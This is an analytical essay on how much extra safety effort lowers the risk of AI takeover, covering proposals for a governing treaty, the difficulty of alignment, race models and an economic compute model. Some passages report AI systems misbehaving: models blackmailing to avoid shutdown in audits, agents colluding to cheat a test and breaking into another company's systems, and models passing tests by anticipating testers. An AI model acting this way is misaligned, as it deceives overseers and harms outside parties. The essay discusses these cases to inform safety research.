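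Estimating how risky the world would be if governments adopted Plan A is also different from estimating how risky it is in the cases where they do adopt it. Governments might agree to a treaty only after a frightening accident. Such an accident could also teach researchers how their models fail and make every company more careful, so part of the lower risk in those cases would come from the accident rather than the treaty. Someone who estimates the risk "given Plan A" may include this effect without noticing. Lifland reduces the problem by assuming that each plan starts at the same time, but the reader still has to imagine why a government would choose each plan.

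The risk difference could also understate what the same amount of time could achieve with a serious research programme. A government that forced companies to slow down might find that the best safety researchers had left, or that the companies had moved their staff to products. None of these scenarios separates the effect of time from that of safety effort, because none gives a risk for ten years with little safety work or for one year with a great deal of it. Estimates for those two cases would be more useful for judging the value of safety effort than another estimate for Plan A or Plan D.

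### Criticism and the authors' replies

Some critics reject the 75 percent figure for rushed development. The writer Timothy B. Lee finds *AI 2040* implausible because he does not accept that a superintelligence would be nearly omnipotent. If he is right, the figure is far too high and careful development has much less risk to remove. Zvi grants that anyone who doesn't expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A and say so plainly. Neither side has found evidence that persuades the other, and Lee attributes the disagreement to deep intuitions.

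Others think the risk estimates for careful development are too low. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who favours a complete halt, expects people who work on alignment with the help of AI to converge on wrong answers. That would undermine Plan A's main source of safety effort, because billions of AI researchers would be making the same mistake faster. One of the AI Futures Project's authors told another critic that a halt was a serious proposal and might be better than Plan A, but the group does not recommend one because it expects a halt to be unstable and hard to win support for. In the Alignment Forum's discussion of *AI 2040*, an author conceded that it may be very difficult to make AI systems good enough at philosophy for a safe handoff, and wished the team had thought about this more carefully. The scenario relies largely on many people making progress over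 years of access to roughly human-level systems.

Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, worries that if the deal broke down, years of restraint could leave the world with huge amounts of compute that nobody had been using to advance AI, which he compares to dry tinder. A race that began then could be much faster than one today, so a failed Plan A might be more dangerous than never having tried. Plan A is partly designed around this risk. Under "mutually assured compute destruction", the US and China would build new data centres where the other could seize or destroy them, so a country that broke the deal would lose its own chips. The AI Futures Project considers this less important for domestic regulation, which would leave less unused compute behind.

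A commenter on the forum version warned that if researchers remain free to publish, someone might discover an algorithm so efficient that dangerous AI runs on modest hardware, and counting chips would no longer help. The commenter wanted severe legal limits on sharing such discoveries. An author called the criticism overstated, because the plan includes significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress, and objected that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and safety cases. Another participant pointed out that if the US and China shared the secret, each government could run the algorithm without the other's knowledge. The commenter agreed that this would still be very bad, and valued secrecy mainly for the delay.

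*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan does not set out how to settle disputes about what the deal prohibits. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning after release, and the governments have to decide whether to allow the research. Such models would be worth a great deal of money, but they would undermine safety cases, which rely on studying a model before anyone uses it. If whichever side pushed harder won disputes like this, the deal would provide less time, and less useful time, than Lifland's six years suggest.

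Most of the remaining objections concern whether governments would adopt the plan. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks that politicians facing angry voters would sooner take over the AI companies than negotiate with China. A METR employee, in *Total research transparency would be nice*, calls full openness "a very tall order" because companies would have to give up extremely valuable secrets, and expects a more limited system based on outside auditors. Marius Hobbhahn's first reaction was that too many unlikely things had to go right, though he came to see this as a sign of how hard the problem is. Greenblatt replies to such objections that Plan A is fairly robust to partial or poor implementation, and that verification and strong transparency alone would achieve much of the benefit. Nobody has published an estimate of takeover risk under such a partial version.

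Richard Ngo, who helped improve the plan, objects that *AI 2040* mixes hope with realism, so readers can't easily tell which events the authors recommend and which they only expect. In response, Thomas Larsen, the lead author, pointed to a supplement that separates the two. The distinction matters for the risk figures because the story describes a successful attempt, while Lifland expects more than a quarter of attempts to end in takeover.

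## How does the answer depend on how hard alignment is?

Extra safety effort prevents a takeover only if alignment is too hard for a rushed developer but not for a careful one. Both developers succeed if alignment is easy, and both fail if it is too hard for anyone and they go ahead anyway. Much of the disagreement about what safety effort achieves is therefore about how hard alignment is, which nobody knows even to within a factor of ten.

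### The middle range

Suppose that alignment takes a fixed amount of work, D, and that any developer who builds very powerful AI after doing less than D loses control of it. The risk under each regime is then the probability that D is greater than the work the regime supplies. Subtracting one risk from the other leaves

risk difference = P(low effort < D ≤ high effort).

Someone who is 95 percent sure that alignment is easy, or 95 percent sure that it is impossible, can expect extra effort to remove at most 5 percentage points of risk.

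Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the possibilities in a similar way. In optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are already largely sufficient. In intermediate scenarios, success takes substantial scientific and engineering effort, and Anthropic expects safety research to matter most here. In pessimistic scenarios, alignment is essentially unsolvable, and the company sees its job as proving this and warning others.

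The simple model assumes that the developer builds the system even if too little safety work has been done. In the pessimistic case, where alignment is impossible, a careful regime could still prevent a takeover by finding this out and stopping. That may be hard to do in time. Anthropic warns that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist.

### Logarithmic returns

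Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a way to estimate the value of extra work on such problems in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). His examples include building an economical fusion reactor and settling the Goldbach conjecture, an old problem about prime numbers. He counts a problem's difficulty as unknown if no tenfold range, such as 100 to 1,000 units of work, has more than a 30 percent chance of containing the answer. A person this uncertain has beliefs that spread smoothly over several orders of magnitude, so Cotton-Barratt treats every tenfold range between the lowest and highest plausible difficulty as equally likely. If those limits are x and y, the chance that z units of work are enough is

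P(success) = log(z/x) / log(y/x).

Suppose alignment could take anywhere from 1 to 1,000,000 units of work, a range of six orders of magnitude. Ten units then give a 1 in 6 chance of success, about 17 percent, and 100 units give 33 percent. Each tenfold increase adds about 17 percentage points, and each doubling adds 5.

Under this rule, the difference in risk depends only on the ratio between the two regimes' efforts. Going from 10 units of effort to 100 reduces risk as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000, although the second increase takes a thousand times as much extra work. If AI labour multiplied the work done under both regimes by 100, both would become safer, but the difference in risk would stay the same until the careful regime reached the upper limit.

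Under this rule, raising safety's share of compute from 1 to 20 percent, a twentyfold increase, would be worth about 22 points. Lifland's estimates imply roughly 15 for a similar change. But Greenblatt's 68-point gap between the best and worst plans would take about 12,000 times as much effort under the rule. He must either have a narrower range of difficulty in mind or expect much of the benefit to come from something besides the amount of work, such as governments' readiness to stop.

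Whole research fields provide some evidence for logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt notes that the number of new drugs approved in the United States each year has not kept up with research spending. Spending has grown exponentially, while the total number of approved drugs has grown roughly linearly, as the rule predicts. He expects higher returns at the start of a field, so the rule may understate what more work on alignment would achieve now. But a field can make discoveries steadily without making the one that would prevent a takeover.

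### Narrow and lopsided spreads

The 17-point difference depends on assuming that the difficulty of alignment is spread evenly over six orders of magnitude. In the table, only the beliefs about difficulty change. A rushed regime always supplies 1,000 units of work and a careful one 10,000.

| Work that alignment requires | Risk under low effort | Risk under high effort | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|
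| Evenly spread from 1 to 1,000,000 units | 50% | 33% | 17 points |
| Evenly spread from 316 to 31,600 units | 75% | 25% | 50 points |
| Evenly spread from 1 to 100 units | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Evenly spread from 100,000 to 10,000,000 units | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Half the probability from 1 to 10 units, the rest spread up to 1,000,000 | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| Half the probability from 100,000 to 1,000,000 units, the rest spread below | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
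| One-third chance of being impossible, otherwise as in the top row | 67% | 56% | 11 points |

A narrow spread can triple the value of extra effort or reduce it to nothing, depending on where it lies. The two lopsided spreads give the same value, so an optimist who puts the risk of a rushed programme at 30 percent and a pessimist who puts it at 70 percent can agree that tenfold more effort would lower the risk by 10 percentage points.

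Alignment may also require a fixed minimum of work. If part of the work is repetitive and always takes 1,000 units of effort, a developer who stops at 900 has gained nothing. Cotton-Barratt gives this as a case where returns to effort are not logarithmic.

### Alignment as ordinary engineering

In *AI Alignment is the Default*, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker doubts that anyone can align a technology that does not exist yet. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he compares alignment to aviation safety. He argues that no grand theory explains why aircraft crash, and that engineers test them, build in redundancy and fix one problem at a time. He expects AI developers to do the same. In *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso reaches a similar conclusion from the behaviour of today's language models, though he is not fully convinced.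 According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

*Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence for this view. Leike, formerly of OpenAI's Superalignment team, now leads alignment science at Anthropic. He reports that Anthropic's models improved greatly between May and November 2025 on automated audits, in which one AI system tries to provoke bad behaviour and another grades the result. Fairly simple additions to the training data reduced one kind of misbehaviour, which included blackmail to avoid being shut down, to essentially zero. Leike also thinks people need to solve only part of the problem themselves, because if they can build a trustworthy AI system that is as good as they are at alignment research, it can work out how to align superintelligence.

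Evan Hubinger, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, replies that developers have met only the easy versions of the problem. Hubinger, who also works at Anthropic, uses a colleague's scale that compares the difficulty of alignment to building a steam engine, running the Apollo programme or solving P versus NP, a famous open question in mathematics. If training away visible faults is enough, he thinks alignment is about as hard as the steam engine, and he expects developers to manage it. But he still thinks Apollo-level difficulty is very possible. People can still read what models do and recognise when something is wrong, but they will lose that check once models act in ways too complex to follow. He worries most about training AI systems to pursue goals in the world over long periods, such as running a business, because this rewards gathering resources and power. In early 2024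 he estimated a 20 to 25 percent chance that such training would be catastrophic, and he says developers have done little of it so far.

Good behaviour from today's models is weaker evidence that alignment is easy if they would probably behave well even if alignment were hard. Suppose someone initially thinks "easy" and "hard" are equally likely, and that models at today's level would certainly behave well if alignment were easy. If the models would also have an 80 percent chance of behaving well in the hard case, seeing good behaviour raises the probability of "easy" only to 56 percent. If that chance were 20 percent, the probability would rise to 83 percent. Hubinger's argument implies a chance closer to 80 percent than to 20.

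In *Nicholas Decker in Hell*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues against the aviation comparison. He imagines Decker enslaved by slow-witted demons who beat him until he stops trying to escape, then plan to make a million copies of him, all stronger than the demons. Decker's obedience while he is weak is little evidence of what the copies will do. An aircraft can't pass a test by working out what the testers want, but in July 2026 OpenAI agents, some of which had certainly been through alignment training, worked together to cheat on a test and broke into another company's systems. Alexander places AI somewhere between aircraft and people, and cites early research suggesting that bad habits learned in one kind of training don't immediately spread to other situations.

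Leike's evidence has also weakened since January, because Anthropic found that its audits had missed serious misalignment. He had called the audits very imperfect and said that researchers were still working "on easy mode". Even if he is right that the problem is solvable, someone still has to solve it, and a developer in enough of a hurry can fail at even an easy problem. *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* makes the related point that an easy technical solution could exist and people might not use it.

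The benefit of extra effort is still limited on the engineering view. Transformer reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, recently cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even if alignment research makes no further progress. On his new estimate, alignment research could lower that risk by at most 8 percentage points.

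### Easy or fiendishly hard

In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, Karnofsky finds it plausible that the problem of aligning roughly human-level AI will be "easy, trivial or nonexistent", and also plausible that it will be "fiendishly hard". He prefers measures that are slightly helpful even with limited success and very helpful with a lot of it.

In the easier cases, Karnofsky hopes developers can reward AI systems accurately enough that deceiving the supervisor rarely helps them. Such systems might then learn to do what the supervisor intends. He also answers some common reasons for expecting alignment to be very hard. AI might far outgrow its supervisors before anyone has an aligned human-level system to help, but he has seen no reason to put the chance of this above 50 percent. Even if only months separate human-level AI from something far stronger, human-level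 systems could do a great deal of safety work in that time. A company several months ahead of its rivals could use its lead for this work, but one in a close race probably couldn't. Karnofsky discloses that his wife is the president of Anthropic and has equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. This is relevant because one of the measures he proposes is a successful, careful AI company.

The problem with this position is that someone can be very uncertain about how hard alignment is without thinking a middling difficulty is likely. A person who gives a 45 percent chance to alignment being trivial, 45 percent to its being out of reach and 10 percent to everything in between would expect extra effort to remove at most 10 percentage points of risk. Karnofsky's belief that modest progress would help requires a fair amount of probability on the cases in between, and his argument about the months after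 human-level AI is a reason to put some there.

### The case for a halt

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four ways the world could respond to advanced AI. Barnett and Scher, who both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rate the risks by judgement and do not give probabilities.

| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | War |
|---|---|---|---|
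| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work together, then stop it | Low | Low |
| US National Project | The US government races to build superintelligence and control AI worldwide | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Private companies continue with little government intervention | High | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Countries slow one another's progress by threatening to sabotage it | Mid | High |

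Barnett and Scher consider every scenario except the halt unacceptably dangerous. They say it is unclear exactly how hard alignment is, but think it may take decades of dedicated work. Researchers cannot properly inspect a model's motives and, according to Barnett and Scher, do not know how to even in principle. Racing leaves less time for research and makes warning signs harder to notice. Barnett and Scher also expect rival states to steal powerful models from companies, which would intensify the race.

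The extra research time from a long halt would not be enough to make AI safe. At a constant rate of work, thirty years produce thirty times as much research as one year. If the difficulty of alignment is spread evenly over six orders of magnitude, that adds only about 25 percentage points to the chance of success. The rest of the benefit has to come from the condition for ending the halt. Barnett and Scher would keep the halt in place until researchers had robust solutions, so a failure to solve alignment would mean a longer halt instead of a takeover. This works only if governments keep to the agreement and can tell a real solution from a false one.

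The best reply to Barnett and Scher is that unacceptable risks can still differ greatly in size. Their "high" rating could cover both a 45 percent and a 95 percent risk, and if governments won't agree to a halt, that difference is what matters. Barnett and Scher partly accept this, since they also suggest research that could make a US national project "marginally safer". They could agree that extra effort halves the risk from a race and still oppose the race.

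### Effort within a race

Greenblatt is the most optimistic about what effort can achieve in bad conditions. Transformer reports that he has written that risk seems "very elastic to how much people try", which fits his advice to concentrate on Plans C and D. If the difficulty of alignment is spread evenly over six orders of magnitude, doubling safety work during a race lowers risk by 5 percentage points, which is a lot for a measure that one company can take without a treaty.

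Nate Soares thinks most of this work misses the problem. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he predicts that an AI system will eventually become able to master fields far outside its training, and that its good behaviour won't carry over as well as its abilities. He does not think the field is trying to solve this. If he is right, doing ten times as much of the current work might barely change the risk, while even a small team working on the right problem might help.

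Some safety work could raise the risk. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) points out that a technique too weak to solve the problem can still make a system look aligned. If extra work solves alignment in 10 percent of possible worlds, but in another 4 percent hides a fault that would have made the developer stop, the net benefit is 6 percentage points. Hiding the fault makes no difference if the company would have released the system anyway, so this danger is greatest for developers who are willing to stop.

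### When more work may not be enough

All these calculations treat difficulty as an amount of work, but it may depend on the kind of work instead. *Ten Levels* ranks how hard alignment could be by which technique would be enough. At the lower levels, training on human feedback works. In the middle, developers need AI systems to help supervise other AI systems, or tools that detect deception inside a model. At level 8, they need a theory of how models generalise before anyone builds the dangerous ones. At level 9, even a thousand times more work on human feedback would not help, because alignment requires abandoning deep learning, the basis of all current frontier models. At level 10, alignment is impossible. The scale only puts the levels in order, and its author expects some steps to be much bigger than others.

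The logarithmic rule can still hold when a problem needs a new idea. The Goldbach conjecture, one of Cotton-Barratt's examples, presumably needs one, and more mathematicians trying more approaches would have a better chance of finding it. The rule does fail if nobody has a workable approach, a case that *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) treats as an exception. A careful regime might then need to put its extra effort into unpopular lines of research, because simply enlarging existing teams would achieve little.

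In the debate *Will we get alignment by default*, Garriga-Alonso's opponent argues that developers may get only one chance at alignment and that current methods are too weak to scale. Garriga-Alonso expects many chances to fail and learn, with each generation of AI helping to align the next. He argues that new models cost so much and improve so gradually that none will suddenly be able to overpower everyone else.

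Careful preparation could matter more if there is only one attempt. Suppose twenty safeguards must all work the first time, and that they fail independently. All twenty work 36 percent of the time if a rushed developer makes each one 95 percent reliable, and 82 percent of the time if a careful developer makes each one 99 percent reliable. If both developers could repair every fault after a failure, both would eventually get all twenty working.

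The careful developer still needs a way to find faults before the real attempt. Hubinger wants researchers to practise on "model organisms", AI systems built with a known form of misalignment, so that they can check whether a training method removes it. They could then apply the successful methods to systems too capable for people to check directly. This would help only if the strongest systems fail in ways that weaker ones can reproduce, and Soares predicts that they won't.

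## How do formal models turn extra effort into lower risk?

In the most detailed formal model of safety effort, a developer that moves compute from serving customers to safety research early on lowers the risk of AI takeover from 75 to 51 percent or, if the risk starts lower, from 25 to 14 percent. Li Gan, the economist who built the model, had to assume how much risk each month of safety research removes, because nobody has measured it. Older models also assume a link between effort and risk. They show what follows from a guess about safety research and which conclusions depend on that guess.

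### Racing teams

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Raising s by 0.01 therefore lowers the risk from a team's own project by one percentage point, but also makes the team slightly less likely to win.

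How much safety the teams choose depends on their number, n, and on their "enmity", e. Enmity is 0 if a team doesn't care who builds the AI and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, and each team makes its best reply to the others, then

risk of disaster = 1 − µ/(en),

or zero if µ is larger than en. With µ = 1 and full enmity, two teams produce a 50 percent risk and five teams produce 80 percent. Halving the enmity brings the risk with five teams down to 60 percent and removes it altogether with two. If two fully hostile teams know each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent, because the leader cuts safety when it can see that its rival is close.

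This explains why competing teams might choose too little safety, but it doesn't help estimate what safety work achieves, because the safety level s is defined as the probability of avoiding disaster. A real developer that doubled its safety research would need another way to measure the change in s.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). If more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Giving every firm more resources, such as compute, always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the danger depends on whether the number of firms is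 above or below that critical number.

Better safety research may not stop a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that repeatedly choose how fast to develop AI. A disaster becomes possible once the leader's capability passes a safety threshold, which rises over time. Even if the threshold rises almost as fast as the firms can advance, racing at full speed can remain an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by slowing down alone.

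Secrecy makes teams safer in Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model but makes restraint harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026). This is probably because the teams choose their safety level once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other. A firm has more reason to hold back if it can see that its rival is holding back too.

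### Jones's spending formula

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones used an explicit formula for what money buys. If a country spends a share x of its GDP on reducing the risk of extinction in each year of a dangerous period, the remaining risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx),

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the fraction of it that spending can remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. In Jones's main case, the starting risk is 1 percent, the period lasts ten years, and money can remove at most half of the risk. Each year's worth of GDP halves whatever is left of the removable part.

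Jones calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year on reducing the risk. Over ten years, this spending totals 1.58 years of GDP and lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Returns diminish as spending rises. The first 1 percent of GDP removes 0.033 percentage points of risk, while going from 15 to 16 percent removes 0.012. In 10 million simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, the best share averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent about two-thirds of the time. In most of the other simulations it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

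These recommendations look too high for the risks that Jones assumes. He puts GDP at $85,000 per person, so spending 1.58 years of GDP costs about $134,000 per person. Removing a third of a percentage point of risk is worth only about $33,000 per person at his value of $10 million per life. The March 2025 version of the model appears to compare the cost of one year's spending with the benefit of ten years' spending.

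If the cost covers all ten years, the best policy in the main case is to spend nothing. Spending becomes worthwhile at an initial risk of about 2.4 percent, and at a 5 percent risk the best amount is about 8 percent of GDP a year. People who believe the much higher risk estimates in the published scenarios would still favour heavy spending. But they would have to reconsider the assumption that money can remove only half of the risk, because under it no budget could bring a 75 percent risk below 37.5 percent.

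### Compute and hazard in Gan's model

Gan models a single regulated developer during the AI Futures Project's 18-month takeoff. At full speed, 50 percent of the compute goes to capability research, 45 percent to customers and 5 percent to safety research, so increasing the safety share means taking compute from capability research or customers.

Capability research has diminishing returns to compute, so with half as much compute it runs at about 71 percent of its former speed (1/√2). Because the developer's total compute doubles every six months, permanently halving capability research's share of compute would delay the end of the takeoff by only 4.1 months.

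The monthly hazard is

hazard = (risk per month + risk per capability step × speed) × e^(−S).

Risk accumulates every month, because a model in use has repeated chances to escape control, and with every capability step, because training a stronger model is dangerous however long it takes. At full speed, these two sources each contribute half of the total. Three-quarters of the hazard falls in the second half of the capability gains. A developer that slows down is exposed to the monthly risk for longer and takes the same number of dangerous steps, but its researchers have more time to learn before each step.

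S is the stock of safety knowledge, measured by its effect on risk. Adding 0.69 to S halves all later hazard, and adding another 0.69 halves it again. Equal additions to S therefore always remove the same fraction of the remaining hazard.

### What a larger safety share buys

Knowledge grows by 0.0861 × y a month, where y depends on the safety share s:

y = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 5%).

At the usual 5 percent safety share, learning, y, is 1. Half of that learning needs no dedicated compute, because a developer can learn by studying models it has already released. The other half has square-root returns, so the developer must quadruple the safety share to double that half.

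If the safety share rises from the usual 5 percent to 14.77 percent, it is 2.95 times as large. The square root of 2.95 is 1.72, so y = 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.72 = 1.36. Over 18 months, the developer gains 0.36 × 0.0861 × 18 = 0.56 more knowledge than it would have at 5 percent. Since e^(−0.56) is 0.57, the hazard at the end of the takeoff is 43 percent lower than it would be at the usual share.

| Safety share, held for 18 months | Learning rate y | Hazard at month 18, compared with a 5% share |
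|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.00 | the same |
| 10% | 1.21 | 27% lower |
| 14.77% | 1.36 | 43% lower |
| 20% | 1.50 | 54% lower |
| 70% (the most Gan allows) | 2.37 | 88% lower |

Increasing the safety share to fourteen times its usual level produces only 2.4 times as much learning. This still lowers risk substantially, because each addition to knowledge multiplies the reduction already achieved.

Extra knowledge takes time to build up, so with a 14.77 percent share, the hazard is only 17 percent lower after six months and 31 percent lower after a year. Over the whole takeoff, the cumulative hazard is 38 percent lower, which reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 58 percent.

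In the same equations, doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent lowers the risk by 10 percentage points, to about 65 percent. That is twice the reduction from doubling effort if the difficulty of alignment is spread evenly over six orders of magnitude. Part of the reason is that Gan's formula leaves out the possibility that alignment is too hard for any extra work to help.

### Spending the compute early

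Gan limits how much customers can lose. In the main comparison, they give up 11.5 percent of the value they would have received during the takeoff. Value rises with the square root of the compute serving them, so each added unit benefits them less. If the developer takes the same share from customers throughout, it can raise safety to 14.77 percent of compute and leave customers with 35.2 percent.

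The developer can do better by concentrating the safety work near the start. One policy gives safety 25.8 percent of compute until AI has made 30 percent of its capability gains, then returns to 5 percent. This lowers the risk to 52 percent. A more finely tuned policy starts with more than a third of compute on safety and returns to 5 percent by the halfway point, which lowers the risk to 51 percent. Under this second policy, customers lose no more than under the constant share, and every capability arrives on its original date.

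Early safety knowledge is more valuable because it reduces nearly all of the later hazard. Using compute for safety early also takes less value from customers, since the developer has fewer chips and weaker models then. A constant 20 percent safety share would result in the same risk, about 51 percent, but customers would lose 18 percent of the value instead of 11.5 percent.

### When capability research should pay

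Safety compute can also come from capability research. At the constant 14.77 percent share, taking one more percentage point of compute from capability research removes 25 percent more hazard than taking it from customers. It delays the end of the takeoff by 0.11 months and gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new capability arrives.

That delay hurts customers because they get better models later. It also postpones the end of the takeoff, when the compute used for capability research is freed. If customers could use that compute immediately, their share would jump from 45 to 95 percent, so they would lose a lot by waiting. If the data centres were unsuitable for serving them, their share would stay at 45 percent and they would lose much less. The break-even share is 63.5 percent. Below it, customers lose less if the extra safety comes from slowing capability research.

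At the main budget, letting the developer cut capability research as well would lower the risk by less than one extra percentage point, even if customers could use none of the freed compute. It makes a bigger difference when customers give up more, as these results from Gan show.

| Value customers give up | Risk if only customers pay | Risk if research can also be cut and customers can use the freed compute | Risk if research can also be cut and they can't |
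|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51% | 51% | 50% |
| 34.5% | 36% | 34% | 28% |
| 69.1% | 30% | 21% | 14.5% |

Customers who have already lost most of their compute place a high value on what is left, so taking the next unit from capability research sacrifices less value. Above a budget of about 30 percent, this holds even if customers could use all the compute that the end of the takeoff would free.

The answer also changes if capability research starts with a larger share of compute. Slowing research then causes less delay per percentage point, and above a starting share of 64 percent, slowing it should be worthwhile however much compute customers can use. Gan thinks Anthropic's accounts suggest such a large share, because at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. But that figure includes free users and internal use, so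 research's share may be below 64 percent.

How customers value their compute matters at least as much. Gan cites estimates that demand for AI services responds only modestly to price in the short run, which suggests that the value of extra compute diminishes faster than it would under a square-root function. If so, capability research should be worthwhile in almost every case. Demand may respond more to price in the longer run.

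How well slowing capability research works depends on how productive safety research is. If safety research were less than about 16 percent as productive as Gan assumes, taking compute from customers would remove more hazard than taking it from capability research. If safety research produced no knowledge, moving compute out of capability research would raise the risk, because the developer would spend longer at each dangerous level.

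### Where the risk figures come from

Gan borrowed the 75 percent risk at full speed from the AI Futures Project, along with its example of a safety-case regime that lowers the risk to 40 percent. To set how effective safety research is in his model, he treated the 40 percent as the result of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, during which safety research continues with its usual share. For one year of research to lower the risk that much, knowledge must grow by 0.0861 a month.

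Gan calls this a modelling choice and says it makes safety research productive. But the 40 percent figure applied to a whole system of regulation, so attributing all of the improvement to a year of research may give research too much credit. In effect, the model uses a judgement about what a strict regime would achieve as an estimate of what extra compute would achieve.

The result changes considerably with the estimate of how much the pause would lower the risk. If the pause would lower it only to 50 percent, the best early policy leaves a risk of 58 percent instead of 51. If the pause would lower it to 30 percent, the policy leaves 43 percent.

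The assumption that half of learning needs no dedicated compute matters even more, and Gan gives no evidence for it. The pause provides no evidence about it either, because safety keeps its usual share throughout. At a constant 14.77 percent safety share, the same equations would give a risk of about 72 percent if nine-tenths of learning needed no dedicated compute, and about 42 percent if all learning needed it. The same increase in effort could therefore reduce risk by 3 percentage points or by 33, depending on this fraction, which nobody has measured.

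### Testing the other assumptions

Gan also modeled safety research in several other ways while keeping the underlying dangers fixed. The risk at full speed changes too, because the developer does some safety research even then. In this table, the higher safety share is a constant 14.5 percent, which customers pay for.

| Change to the model | Risk at full speed | Risk with the higher safety share | Cut in cumulative hazard |
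|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 58% | 37% |
| Safety research is half as productive | 94% | 88% | 21% |
| Safety research is a quarter as productive | 98% | 97% | 12% |
| Knowledge loses value as models get stronger | 87% | 77% | 29% |
| Learning depends on the amount of compute | 59% | 35% | 52% |
| Danger continues after the takeoff | 99.98% | 99.25% | over 40% |

In the main model, learning depends on the share of compute spent on safety, so eight times as much compute at the same share produces no extra knowledge per month. If learning depends on the amount of safety compute instead, growing compute makes full-speed development safer, and the larger share removes 24 percentage points of risk instead of 17. The main model may understate how much extra compute reduces risk. It could also overstate this if research is less productive than assumed or if knowledge doesn't carry over to stronger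 models.

The main model assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff, on the view that an expert-level AI still under human control could help align its successors. In the last row, the danger instead continues at its final level and declines only gradually as knowledge grows, which makes catastrophe almost certain under either policy. The extra effort still removes over 40 percent of the hazard, but so much remains that the probability of catastrophe barely falls.

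The length of the takeoff also matters. If it lasts 36 months and the risk at full speed is still 75 percent, the best early policy lowers the risk to 25 percent, because researchers have twice as long to learn. Forecasters' estimates of how long a takeoff would last differ by more than a factor of two.

The developer in Gan's model also obeys the regulator and does not try to win a race. The model represents rivals only by requiring that no capability arrive more than 12 months late. Suppose instead that three companies contribute equally to the 75 percent risk and only one adopts the best early policy. If the other two carry on as before, the total risk falls only to about 69 percent, and the race models suggest that those two might speed up instead.

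### Which conclusions survive

The best early policy removes about 49 percent of the cumulative hazard, whether the risk at full speed is 5 percent or 90 percent. This constant proportion is more an assumption than a finding, because Gan scales the effect of the pause in the same way each time. If takeover is unlikely because alignment is easy, safety research might contribute much less.

The advice to do safety work early is more robust. Concentrating the work early beat a constant share by 0.5 to 8.5 percentage points in every case Gan tested, varying the mix of monthly and step risk, the timing of the danger, the effect of the pause and the starting risk. Early work loses one of its advantages if learning depends on the amount of compute, because the same share of a larger stock then produces more learning later. But early knowledge still protects against more of the danger.

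Waiting could be better if safety research became much more productive during the takeoff. Gan calculates that its productivity would have to rise more than 3.2-fold for safety's share to start growing relative to customers' share. AI agents might make that increase possible if people had to do only a small part of the work. Researchers might also learn more from advanced models if the most serious faults don't appear in earlier ones. A developer that expected either would want to save more safety compute for later stages.

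A regulator can also choose a reasonable safety share without knowing how productive safety research will be. Gan compared constant shares chosen in advance with the best ones a fully informed regulator could choose. At the main budget, not knowing this productivity raised the risk by at most 0.15 percentage points. Higher productivity makes every policy within the budget work better, but it barely changes which one is best.

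Capability spillover is a bigger problem. With spillover, extra safety work brings better models sooner, which makes up for some of what customers lose. A regulator can therefore require a larger safety share within the same budget. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's spillover rate of one-fifth and finds that a regulator that didn't know about the spillover could end up with a risk 5.9 percentage points higher than necessary.

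## What evidence could measure the difference?

Researchers can't run AI development twice, so they can't measure the risk difference directly. They can measure intermediate steps, such as how often auditors find a hidden fault or how often a model does harm in a simulated test. Better tools and cleaner training have made a large difference to some of these measures. Experts still have to judge how much that changes takeover risk, and the measurements are most useful for checking their judgements.

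### Asking experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe ranging from 99 percent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to effectively zero, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. When views differ this much, a survey's average depends mostly on who answers it. Asking each expert to estimate the risk at several levels of safety effort avoids part of this problem, because the difference between low and high effort can then be calculated from the same person's answers.

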